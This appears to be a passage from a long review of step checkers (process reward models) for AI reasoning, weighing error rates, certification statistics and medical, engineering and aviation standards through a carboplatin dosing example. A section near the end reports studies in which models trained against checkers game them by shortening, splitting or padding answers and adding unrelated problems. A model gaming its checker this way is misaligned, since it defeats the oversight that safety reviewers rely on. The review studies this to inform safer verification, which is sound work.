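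Recomputation is the weakest method in the table, because the arithmetic can be correct even when any of the five errors is present. Learned scores seem to do better, but two strong checkers gave high scores to the step after the skipped prime number. Half of the table's cells, including most of those for solvers, are based on argument alone.

### Scoring a step against the whole chain

Most step checkers score each step before processing the later ones, so they score "trip fuel is 23 tonnes" before they reach the line that adds cargo. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a checker whose input for each step contains the question, the earlier steps with the checker's own verdict on each, the step itself and all the later steps.

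GPRM then writes an analysis of whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it still helps answer the question, and whether it is correct in itself. The analysis ends in a verdict, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

The first stage of training used correct solutions in which a larger model had planted errors and explained them. The second stage used hard cases from PRM800K. Those solutions stop at the first error, so a model wrote endings for them, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the endings with a wrong final answer. The second stage therefore has no examples of a wrong step that leads to a right answer.

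The larger of two GPRM versions scored 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench, compared with R-PRM's 70.4 and 66.8. However, o1-mini had already reached 87.9 on ProcessBench as an LLM judge. On the missing-conditions part of PRMBench, GPRM scored 65.9, R-PRM 61.2 and humans 81.6. GPRM's lead over R-PRM was smaller there than on PRMBench overall.

Seeing the later steps seems to help more with locating errors than with noticing them. Without those steps, a smaller version of the checker lost 16.0 points on ProcessBench, which counts a flag on the wrong step as a miss, but only 1.3 on PRMBench. In a separate breakdown, the checker without later steps missed 13.2% of errors and flagged the wrong step for another 37.6%. Adding the later steps cut wrong-step flags to 15.7%. This would help someone who has to correct the calculation more than a hospital that only needs to know it contains an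 error.

### Naming the earlier results that a step uses

Another approach is to have every step name the earlier results it uses. If the dose line names the capped GFR as its source, fixed code can compare the two numbers and reject a chain that caps the GFR at 125 but calculates the dose with 255. The same links would show which parts of a flight plan are out of date after the cargo changes, much as a spreadsheet updates every cell that depends on an edited one. The links can't show that a result is missing if no step refers to it.

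*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, GoV. It treats each result as a point in a graph, with arrows from the results it depends on. An LLM judge checks each point only after everything it depends on has passed, and the process stops at the first error.

The first test of GoV used number triangles. Each triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each pair of neighbours is added to form the next row until one number remains. A triangle that starts with eight numbers contains 28 additions. Half of the triangles had one wrong digit. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once, and 98.1 with GoV, which checked one addition at a time.

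This is weaker evidence for checking the links between steps than it looks. The prompt contained only the addition, so a number miscopied from the row above would pass if the sum was right. The test covers only errors within a step, and a calculator would have found all of them.

For ordinary text, GoV doesn't name earlier results either. It takes one paragraph at a time and gives the judge all the paragraphs before it. An earlier method, PARC, does try to pick out the premises of each step:

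| F1 with Qwen2.5-72B | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 75.6 | 60.7 |
| PARC, with selected premises | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| GoV, with all earlier text | 80.3 | 75.2 |

Fang and colleagues attribute PARC's lower scores to mistakes in selecting premises. They took PARC's figures from a public reply by its developers, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that the benefit comes mainly from checking one paragraph at a time. Links would probably be more reliable if the program that writes the chain recorded them, instead of a model inferring them afterwards.

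### Where an error begins and where it shows

The first step that a judge rejects isn't always the one that caused the problem. In a carboplatin calculation, an AI might label the GFR "measured", skip the cap for that reason, and later state that the value was estimated with the Cockcroft–Gault formula. The contradiction appears only in that last step, after the wrong label has already led the AI to skip the cap.

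*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called PRO for tracing such errors back. (Two other Wangs led *Math-Shepherd* and *From Scores to Steps*.) PRO uses an LLM judge without further training. The judge checks whether each block of text follows from what came before and whether the next block can build on it. If the block follows but the next one can't build on it, the judge splits the two blocks into smaller steps and checks again.

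The error first shows at the earliest remaining fault. The judge then lists up to five steps where the error might have begun, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewritten step fits the steps around it. Finally, it chooses the most likely source.

The rewriting test could make the true source of an error look less likely than a step that didn't cause it. Suppose the source is a clearance of 225 that should be 255. After the judge corrects it, the next line still calculates with 225, so the two lines no longer match. The final choice also takes other evidence into account, which may limit the problem.

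On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO located between zero and 5.8 percentage points more of the first errors than GoV, depending on the judge. The gains were larger on 450 medical chains, which Wang and colleagues corrupted in the same way as MedPRMBench, but so were the losses:

| Judge | First errors located, whole chain at once | First errors located, PRO | Correct chains accepted, whole chain at once | Correct chains accepted, PRO |
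|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.8% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.1% | 38.2% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.9% | 42.2% | 33.3% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6% | 27.1% | 95.6% | 86.7% |

With every judge, PRO failed to locate more than half of the first errors and rejected at least one in eight correct chains. Newer judges may do better, but with the ones tested, PRO is more useful for finding the source of a suspected error than for deciding whether a chain is safe.

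It's also unclear how much each part of PRO contributes. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B, removing any one part reduced the share of errors located from 68.1% to below 60%. But GoV, which has none of these parts, also located 68.1% with the same model.

### Training on paired chains

These methods change what a checker or judge sees, whereas *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) changes the training examples. A program builds a correct chain of logical steps, and a symbolic prover (software that tests whether a conclusion follows from given facts) confirms each step. The program then corrupts one step and recalculates everything after it. For most error types, the prover also confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A language model turns both chains into ordinary sentences with the same names and details.

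In one example of a missing prerequisite, a baker is gloomy. By one rule, he wouldn't be gloomy if exactly one of two things were true: baking brings him joy, or he makes animal-shaped pastries. So either both are true or neither is. The correct chain first establishes that he makes the pastries, then concludes that baking brings him joy. The corrupted chain omits the step about the pastries but reaches the same conclusion and the same final answer, as when a calculation omits a dose cap that wouldn't have changed the dose.

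In a reversed-rule error, the corrupted chain concludes that A is true from "if A, then B" and the fact that B is true. Only 6.5% of the 20,000 training examples contain this error, and 4.3% contain a missing prerequisite. More than half confuse "and", "or" and "either but not both", a less likely mistake in a dose calculation.

Chi and Wang used the trained checkers to choose among eight answers to each question on seven logic tests. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B, the trained checker's choices averaged 59.1% accuracy, compared with 52.8% for the untrained model's. They report 57.4% for majority voting, but the seven scores they list for it average 60.9%, which would put it ahead of the checker. At least one listed figure must be wrong, because on one test majority voting scores above the supposed upper limit. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the checker clearly beat majority voting (61.5% to 54.0%).

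Transfer to mathematics was weak. Training raised the Llama checker's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2, still well below the 31.5 of Math-Shepherd's checker. These scores don't measure how many missing prerequisites the checker finds. The medical experiments with missed safety checks are better evidence that such examples help.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

A chain of written steps can look sound even if the model didn't get its answer from it. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose testing this by changing a pivotal step. A model edits one claim and records in advance how the answer should change. Separate validators confirm that the edit changes nothing else. A language model then reads the edited chain and answers again.

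If the edit changes the carboplatin patient's clearance from 255 to 100 mL/min, for example, the dose should fall from 1,400 to 625 mg. If the answer stays at 1,400 mg, it doesn't depend on the clearance line. If it falls as expected, the chain passes even though it still lacks the cap.

A different edit could expose the missing cap. Changing 255 to 200 lowers the uncapped dose from 1,400 to 1,125 mg, while a chain that applies the cap still gives 750 mg. But only someone who knew about the cap would expect the dose to stay the same.

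The proposed score combines this test with three other measures: whether each step seems valid, how often repeated attempts reach the same answer, and how similar their reasoning is. If any of the four is near zero, the total is too. The score needs no reference solution, but it rises when the attempts agree, even if they all omit the cap.

Shukla and colleagues have not yet reported results. They plan to label 2,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and they expect to withhold a chain's score when fewer than two of its edits are usable. Assuming that 55% of edits are usable, the score would be withheld for 42.5% of chains with three attempted edits and 13.1% of chains with five.

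### Running code to expose silent errors

Some errors are visible only in the data. A program might read the first creatinine value in a patient's record instead of the latest and still run without any warning. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, call these silent errors. In one example, an AI system wrote code to draw a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map. The code ran and saved an image, but the image didn't show the zone. An existing step checker marked the step as correct.

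Their own checker, DataPRM, can write code and run it on the same files before it scores a step, then run more if the first result is inconclusive. It can also query documents and images through other models. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for an error that the analysis can't recover from, and 0.5 for a mistake that reveals something useful, such as guessing a column name and getting an error message. The middle score avoids penalizing a system for finding and fixing its own mistakes.

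Qiu and colleagues tested DataPRM by having it choose among 16 attempts at each task. On DABStep, a test of data analysis, it chose correctly on 40.9% of tasks, compared with 38.0% for majority voting and 29.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. On 78 scientific tasks, DataPRM got 20 right and majority voting got 18. The paper's headline gains of about 7 and 11 points are larger because the paper compares DataPRM's choices with the model's unaided answers.

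Access to the data explains only part of the small gain over majority voting. On DABStep, a version of DataPRM that could run its code on the data beat one that couldn't by 2.7 points with four attempts per task, but by only 0.9 with 16. These scores count correct final answers, so they don't measure how many silent errors DataPRM catches. Giving the checker access to the data still suits medical calculations, where many of the remaining errors come from the inputs. A checker with access to the patient's record could look up the date of the creatinine value, which rereading the chain would not reveal.

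### Tracking units

Simpler checks could catch some of the same errors. Unit tracking is a deterministic check that attaches a unit to every number and carries the units through the calculation. Suppose a patient weighs 154 lb and needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. If a model takes the pounds for kilograms, it calculates 770 mg. With units, the same line is

5 mg/kg × 154 lb = 770 mg × lb/kg

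The pounds and kilograms don't cancel, so the software either stops or converts the weight:

154 lb × 0.454 kg/lb = 69.9 kg

5 mg/kg × 69.9 kg = 350 mg

A check of dimensions alone would miss this error because it compares only kinds of quantity, and pounds and kilograms both measure mass. It would catch the inverted hydraulic radius, which has different dimensions from the correct one.

Unit tracking also depends on correct labels. If someone enters a weight of 154 pounds in a field marked "kg", the units still cancel, and at 5 mg/kg the software accepts a dose of 770 mg. Conversion factors need unit labels too. The 1.77 used on Flight 143 had none, and staff knew it only as "specific gravity".

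Now suppose the model takes a weight of 95 kg from another patient's chart. The dose comes out as 475 mg, which is over a third too high. Unit tracking can't catch this error because every unit is correct.

Unit checking can't catch the missing carboplatin cap either, because multiplying AUC in mg × min/mL by clearance in mL/min gives milligrams with or without the cap. It also has trouble with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, where years times kilograms divided by mg/dL doesn't reduce to mL/min. The formula is a statistical fit whose constants have unstated units, so someone has to tell the software which unit each input needs.

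### Required-step checklists

A checklist can make an omission visible by listing the lines that a calculation must contain. For carboplatin, it might look like this:

| Required line | What code can test |
|---|---|
| Source of the GFR | Is it either "measured" or "estimated"? |
| GFR after the cap | If estimated, is it at most 125 mL/min? |
| GFR in Calvert's formula | Is it the same number as in the line above? |
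| Dose | Is it AUC × (GFR + 25), in milligrams? |

The chain that gives a dose of 1,400 mg fails because it has no second line. A chain that caps the GFR at 125 but then calculates with 255 fails on its third line.

But if the model labels an estimated GFR as "measured", the cap no longer applies and 1,400 mg passes every test. Code can check that a label is present and consistent with the other lines, but not whether it is true. A creatinine value from the wrong day would pass too.

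A checklist also covers only what its writers include. The design loop, for example, lacked a construction rule until Jiang and colleagues added it.

### Recalculating from the source data

Another patient's weight, entered by mistake, would pass both the unit check and such a checklist. Independent recalculation could catch it. A second person or program calculates the dose from the patient's record without seeing the first result, and fixed code compares the two doses. If the first calculation used 95 kg from the wrong chart and the second uses the correct 70 kg, the results are 475 and 350 mg, and someone has to find out why they differ. If the second calculation starts from the first one's list of inputs, it also gives 475 mg and adds nothing to ordinary recomputation.

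In theory, the benefit of a second calculation is large. If each calculation is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and the error goes unnoticed only if both give the same wrong dose. But two pharmacists who follow the dosing section of the 2025 carboplatin label will both arrive at 1,400 mg.

Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. In Ye and colleagues' audit, physicians' answers differed from those of the repeated runs in 13 of 50 contested cases. A second model would probably help catch misread notes, but both models could have learned Calvert's formula from sources that leave out the cap.

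## What it would take to certify a calculation

All of these checks let some errors through. Before a hospital acts on a dose that has passed a check, it needs to know how often doses that pass it are wrong.

### The chance that a passed calculation is wrong

The answer depends on three shares:

p = share of all calculations that are wrong before the check

m = share of the wrong calculations that the checker misses

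f = share of the correct calculations that it flags by mistake

Of all calculations, a share pm is wrong but passes, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is correct and passes. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives

chance that a passed calculation is wrong = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The table applies this to 10,000 dose calculations, with p = 5% and f = 2%.

| | m = 7.7% | m = 46.6% |
|---|---|---|
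| Wrong calculations | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong calculations that pass | about 39 | 233 |
| Correct calculations that pass | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Chance that a passed calculation is wrong | 0.4% (one in 243) | 2.4% (one in 41) |

This is an illustration, not a forecast for any hospital. The 5% is invented, and the other rates come from the medical checker that Wu and colleagues trained. It flagged the first error in 92.3% of corrupted chains. At most 7.7% of those chains passed with no flag, because a flag on another step would have stopped some of the rest. But the errors were planted, and most chains contained several. The checker also accepted 46.6% of individual steps that had a missed prerequisite. Applying that rate to a whole chain assumes that the chain has no other error and that the missed prerequisite affects only one step.

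The miss rate also depends on which errors the model makes. Suppose 1,000 calculations include 40 with wrong arithmetic and 10 with a missed prerequisite. At its single-step miss rates of 2.5% and 46.6%, the checker misses about one of the 40 and five of the 10. If a calculator program then eliminates the model's arithmetic errors, the number of wrong calculations falls from 50 to 10, but the number the checker misses falls only from about six to about five, because it was already catching nearly all the arithmetic errors.

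### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a developer gives a checker n wrong calculations and it catches them all. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the m for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Claimed miss rate | Wrong calculations needed, with none missed | Calculations to collect if 5% are wrong |
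|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | about 600 |
| At most 1% | 299 | about 6,000 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 60,000 |

After one miss, the developer would need to test 473 wrong calculations instead of 299 to claim a miss rate of at most 1%.

A hospital might want no more than one wrong dose among every 10,000 that pass the check. If 5% of calculations are wrong and the false-alarm rate is 2%, the formula gives a maximum miss rate of 0.19%. To prove that it meets this limit, a checker would have to catch about 1,600 wrong calculations without a miss, which means testing it on about 32,000 calculations in total. Somebody would have to know the right answer to each one, and in MedCalc-Bench at least a quarter of the reference answers were doubtful.

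Planting errors is much faster than waiting for them to occur, but the limit of 3/n then holds only for errors like the planted ones. To claim a limit of 1% for each of the 14 error types in Wu and colleagues' test, a developer would need 299 examples of each, or 4,186 in total.

The tests must also be independent. The 440 runs of the solver-based design loop were repeats of 44 cases. If none had failed, 3/n would have given an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.7% for 440 independent tests, but 6.8% for 44. A result also applies only to the versions tested, because a new model may make different mistakes.

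### When the model and the checker share a blind spot

A model and its checker can share an error, just as two separate calculations can. Multiplying the model's error rate by the checker's miss rate gives the rate of undetected errors only if the checker is no more likely to miss the model's errors than any others. If both learned Calvert's formula without the cap, the model will tend to omit it and the checker will tend to miss the omission.

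The following example uses invented rates for 10,000 carboplatin patients, again with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Estimated clearance | Up to 125 mL/min | Above 125 mL/min | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong doses from the model | 190 | 300 | 490 |
| Share of these that the checker misses | 5% | 90% | 57% |
| Wrong doses that pass | about 10 | 270 | about 280 |
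| Chance that a passed dose is wrong | 0.1% | 58% | 2.9% |

If the developer had measured the miss rate by planting one error in every patient's calculation, the result would have been 9.25%, because most patients are in the easy group. Multiplying that by the model's error rate of 4.9% predicts that about 45 wrong doses would pass, but about 280 actually do.

The overall figure of 2.9% is also a poor guide for any individual patient. A pass is very reliable for most patients, but a passed dose is more likely to be wrong than right for patients who need the cap.

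This problem predates language models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately and ran every version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than independent errors would explain. Some inputs were difficult for many of the programmers, even though they hadn't copied from each other.

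The formula still works when errors are shared if m is measured on the model's own mistakes. For the patients in the table, that would give 57% instead of 9.25%. Planted errors can't replace this measurement, however many are used.

### Training and selecting against a checker

Suppose a hospital's software tries again whenever the checker flags a dose. This helps if the model sometimes gets the dose right. But if it leaves out the cap every time, and the checker catches 53.4% of these chains depending on their wording, a wrong dose passes on the first attempt 46.6% of the time. The chance that one passes within five attempts is

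1 − 0.534⁵ = 96%

This assumes that the checker's verdicts on different attempts are independent. Sending the first flagged dose to a pharmacist would avoid the problem.

Training a model on a checker's scores can have a similar effect, because the model learns to produce the kinds of answer the checker scores highly. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes two attempts to add step scores to the training of an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model. Both produced lower test accuracy than the same training without step scores. Answers also became shorter, with fewer steps, and the paper concludes that the models "sidestep PRM [process reward model] scrutiny".

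The paper attributes the shorter answers to the checker's training data. Every step after a first error was labeled bad, so the checker learned to score late steps low, and the model learned to write fewer of them. This makes omissions more likely, since a shorter chain has fewer lines that could be wrong.

In one example, three neighbouring angles are in the ratio 2:3:4, and the angle between the bisectors of the first and third is 84°. The model describes this setup correctly, but in the last step it calculates the first angle as 2/9 of 84°, or about 18.7°. The 84° covers the whole middle angle but only half of each of the other two, so it equals 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 parts of the ratio. One part is therefore 14°, and the first angle is 28°.

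The checker's ability to rank solutions and find errors stayed largely stable throughout this training, so a ranking test wouldn't have revealed the problem. A third method, which worked better, gave full reward for a right answer, half for a right answer if the step scores dropped sharply along the way, and none for a wrong answer. However, this method requires the right answer to every training problem.

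Models can also exploit the way a checker counts steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), some learned to split simple operations into many trivial steps, which raised the average score. Under a different scoring rule, others put the whole solution into a single step to score one out of one. Some added another problem to their answer, and the checker gave that a perfect score although the real task was unsolved.

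*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can calculate exactly how good an answer is, which nobody can do in most such experiments. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the program could determine exactly which features of the request mattered. The researchers trained the model with a checker that rewarded it for naming enough features to justify the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered.

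Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. In all ten repeat runs, training with the overgenerous checker produced a worse model than training on the exact score, although the gap varied and was within the margin of error in three runs.

Arunkumar and colleagues also examined a checker whose copy of the policy lacked one rule, like a dose checker without the cap. With the most influential rule missing, it got the decision wrong for 10.1% of all 124,416 possible requests. But when it compared two explanations, it ranked the worse one higher only 4.2% of the time. A developer who looked only at rankings could easily overlook the missing rule.

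Better checkers reduce the damage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a medical model trained with a weak checker improved on an outside health test for a while, then lost a quarter of its gain, even though the scores the checker gave it had risen sharply. A model trained with a stronger checker kept improving until the end of training.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that training tolerates errors in the rewards. But it had no dedicated test for whether models exploited the checker, and one small model's answers to health questions shrank from 808 tokens (words or parts of words) to about one. In other runs, answers grew until many were cut off at the length limit. This happened with every checker, so the training setup may have been the cause.

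A miss rate measured before such training may therefore be far lower than the true rate afterwards. A developer would have to measure it again on the trained model's answers, preferably with help from people or a checker that had no part in the training. Even a reliable checker scores only the steps a model writes down, which may not be the ones that produced its answer.

### Medicine: a professional who can review the reasons

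Regulators and professions rarely ask for a miss rate. They ask who is relying on a tool, and for what. In the United States, the law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the raw output of a laboratory instrument.
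- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A carboplatin calculator that uses a creatinine value from the patient's record could probably meet the first three conditions. The last is the most important for step checkers. A pharmacist can review a written chain that shows its formula and inputs, but a score of 0.99 comes with no reasoning to review. Even a chain that shows both may not be enough if, like the 1,400 mg calculation, it leaves out a rule the pharmacist doesn't know.

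Software that meets the four conditions is exempt from FDA review before sale, according to Frier Levitt, a US law firm. The FDA has therefore not certified the software, and the professional has to judge its advice. FDA slides also describe a policy of not enforcing device rules for some software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. This could matter for dose calculators, which usually produce one number. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the 6 January version of the guidance, replaced later that month, doesn't specifically mention AI.

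Hospitals already use independent double checks for high-risk drugs, in which two people check a dose separately. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks prevent more errors than single checks.

One reason may be that few double checks are independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed nurses in a children's hospital giving 3,563 doses that required a double check (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Only 36 doses got an independent one. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double checks had no significant association with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to do an optional double check, though nurses may have been more careful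 in those cases anyway.

The study is about giving drugs rather than calculating doses, but a pharmacist who sees a step checker's score of 0.99 before recalculating a dose is in the same position as the second nurse. As a precaution, the software could hide the score until the pharmacist has entered a result.

### Structural engineering: an independent check and a signature

Structural engineers check a design more thoroughly when its failure would have more serious consequences. An annex to the 2002 edition of EN 1990, the basic Eurocode standard, describes three levels of checking. For the least critical structures, designers may check their own work. For ordinary structures, the checker is a colleague who didn't work on the design, and for the most critical ones, it is a separate organisation.

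An engineer then takes responsibility for the design. In the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the plans, and the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids signing plans that weren't prepared under the engineer's direction and control. An engineer who received a finished beam design and a step score from an AI system would find it hard to meet that standard without working through the design.

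A signature on a calculation identifies someone who had to be competent to judge the design, could have refused to sign, and may lose their licence for negligence. It doesn't make the calculation correct, as the loss of Sleipner A showed. A step checker holds no licence, so its developer or the engineer who relied on it would have to answer for a missed load factor.

As with doses, an independent check should start from the source, here the drawings and the building's intended use, because the AI's list of loads might already lack the required factors.

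### Aviation: qualification depends on reliance

Aviation authorities approve software largely on evidence of how developers specified, built and tested it. DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, is strictest for Level A software, whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. At this level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. In ordinary code, "the GFR is estimated" and "it exceeds 125" would be two such conditions. A neural network has no separate lines of code for these conditions, so developers can't apply this test to its internal workings in the same way.

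Testing alone couldn't provide the necessary evidence. For large aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use to write or check such software. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The requirements are strictest for tools that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software. They are less strict for tools that could only fail to detect one, but may become stricter if developers use the tool's results to justify skipping other checks.

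Neither standard was designed for the office software behind a flight plan. For a scheduled flight by a US airline, a dispatcher and the captain must both sign the release, and may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. DO-330's approach would still suit a step checker well. Under it, a score that only adds a warning would need less evidence than one that lets the dispatcher skip a fuel check.

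The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar view of AI tools. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) wrote that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If an organisation relies on the output for a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA also cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

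EASA's suggested questions for regulators would be demanding for a step checker. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. For a fuel calculation, the developer would have to test cases with late cargo, failed gauges and unusual units, and keep monitoring performance after approval.

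These principles are not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The September paper mentions only the first proposal. EASA also published a new draft of its technical guidance in June and accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

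The first proposal responds to the EU AI Act. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In aviation, the Act's requirements take effect through aviation rules instead.

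### Step checkers as one layer

The best argument for step checkers is that they don't have to be perfect to prevent harm. In the first table, even with a miss rate of 46.6%, the checker stops 267 of 500 wrong doses. It also raises 190 false alarms, so 58% of its flags are right. A hospital would probably accept that workload for a dangerous drug.

A step checker should be compared with current practice, in which independent double checks are rare even when hospitals require them. It can read every chain of steps, day or night, without fatigue, and it can flag errors that nobody has written a rule for. It would add another chance to catch a mistake, and fixed rules, unit tracking and a pharmacist's review could all remain in place.

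This argument depends on people continuing to check as carefully as before. Suppose a pharmacist working alone catches 80% of wrong doses, so 100 of the 500 reach patients. Suppose also that staff correct every wrong dose the checker flags.

| | Wrong doses the pharmacist must find | Share the pharmacist catches | Wrong doses that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step checker | 500 | 80% | 100 |
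| Step checker, same care | 233 | 80% | about 47 |
| Step checker, less care after a pass | 233 | 50% | about 117 |

The checker halves the harm if the pharmacist remains careful but increases it if they relax too much. It breaks even if the pharmacist catches 57% of the errors in doses the checker has passed. The pharmacist might catch fewer without becoming careless, because the errors that get past the checker may also be the hardest for a person to notice.

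A hospital could test whether pharmacists check less carefully when they see a passing score. It could show the checker's scores for some doses, hide them for others, and compare how many errors the pharmacists find. A checker that only flags possible errors and never displays a pass gives pharmacists less reason to relax.

### A step score as a certificate

A certificate is supposed to let someone act without repeating the work behind it. A laboratory scale's calibration certificate, for example, normally lists the instrument, the range tested, the date, the uncertainty and the laboratory responsible. A step score of 0.99 includes none of this information, so a pharmacist can't tell from it which errors the developer tested, whether the patient resembles those in the test, or who is accountable if the dose is wrong.

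Better calibration wouldn't be enough. Even if 99% of calculations scored at 0.99 were correct, nearly all the wrong ones might be for patients who need the cap. Calibrating separately for these patients would help, but only someone who already knew about the cap would think to do it.

A certificate could cover a narrow use. A developer might seek approval for a checker that handles only carboplatin doses for adults, with a fixed version of the model, a defined list of inputs and tests that include hundreds of real errors. An accountable body could judge that evidence, but for a use this narrow, fixed code can enforce the formula, the units and the cap. A learned checker could add the most where nobody can list the required steps in advance, but that is also where it is hardest to show that the tests covered the errors that matter.
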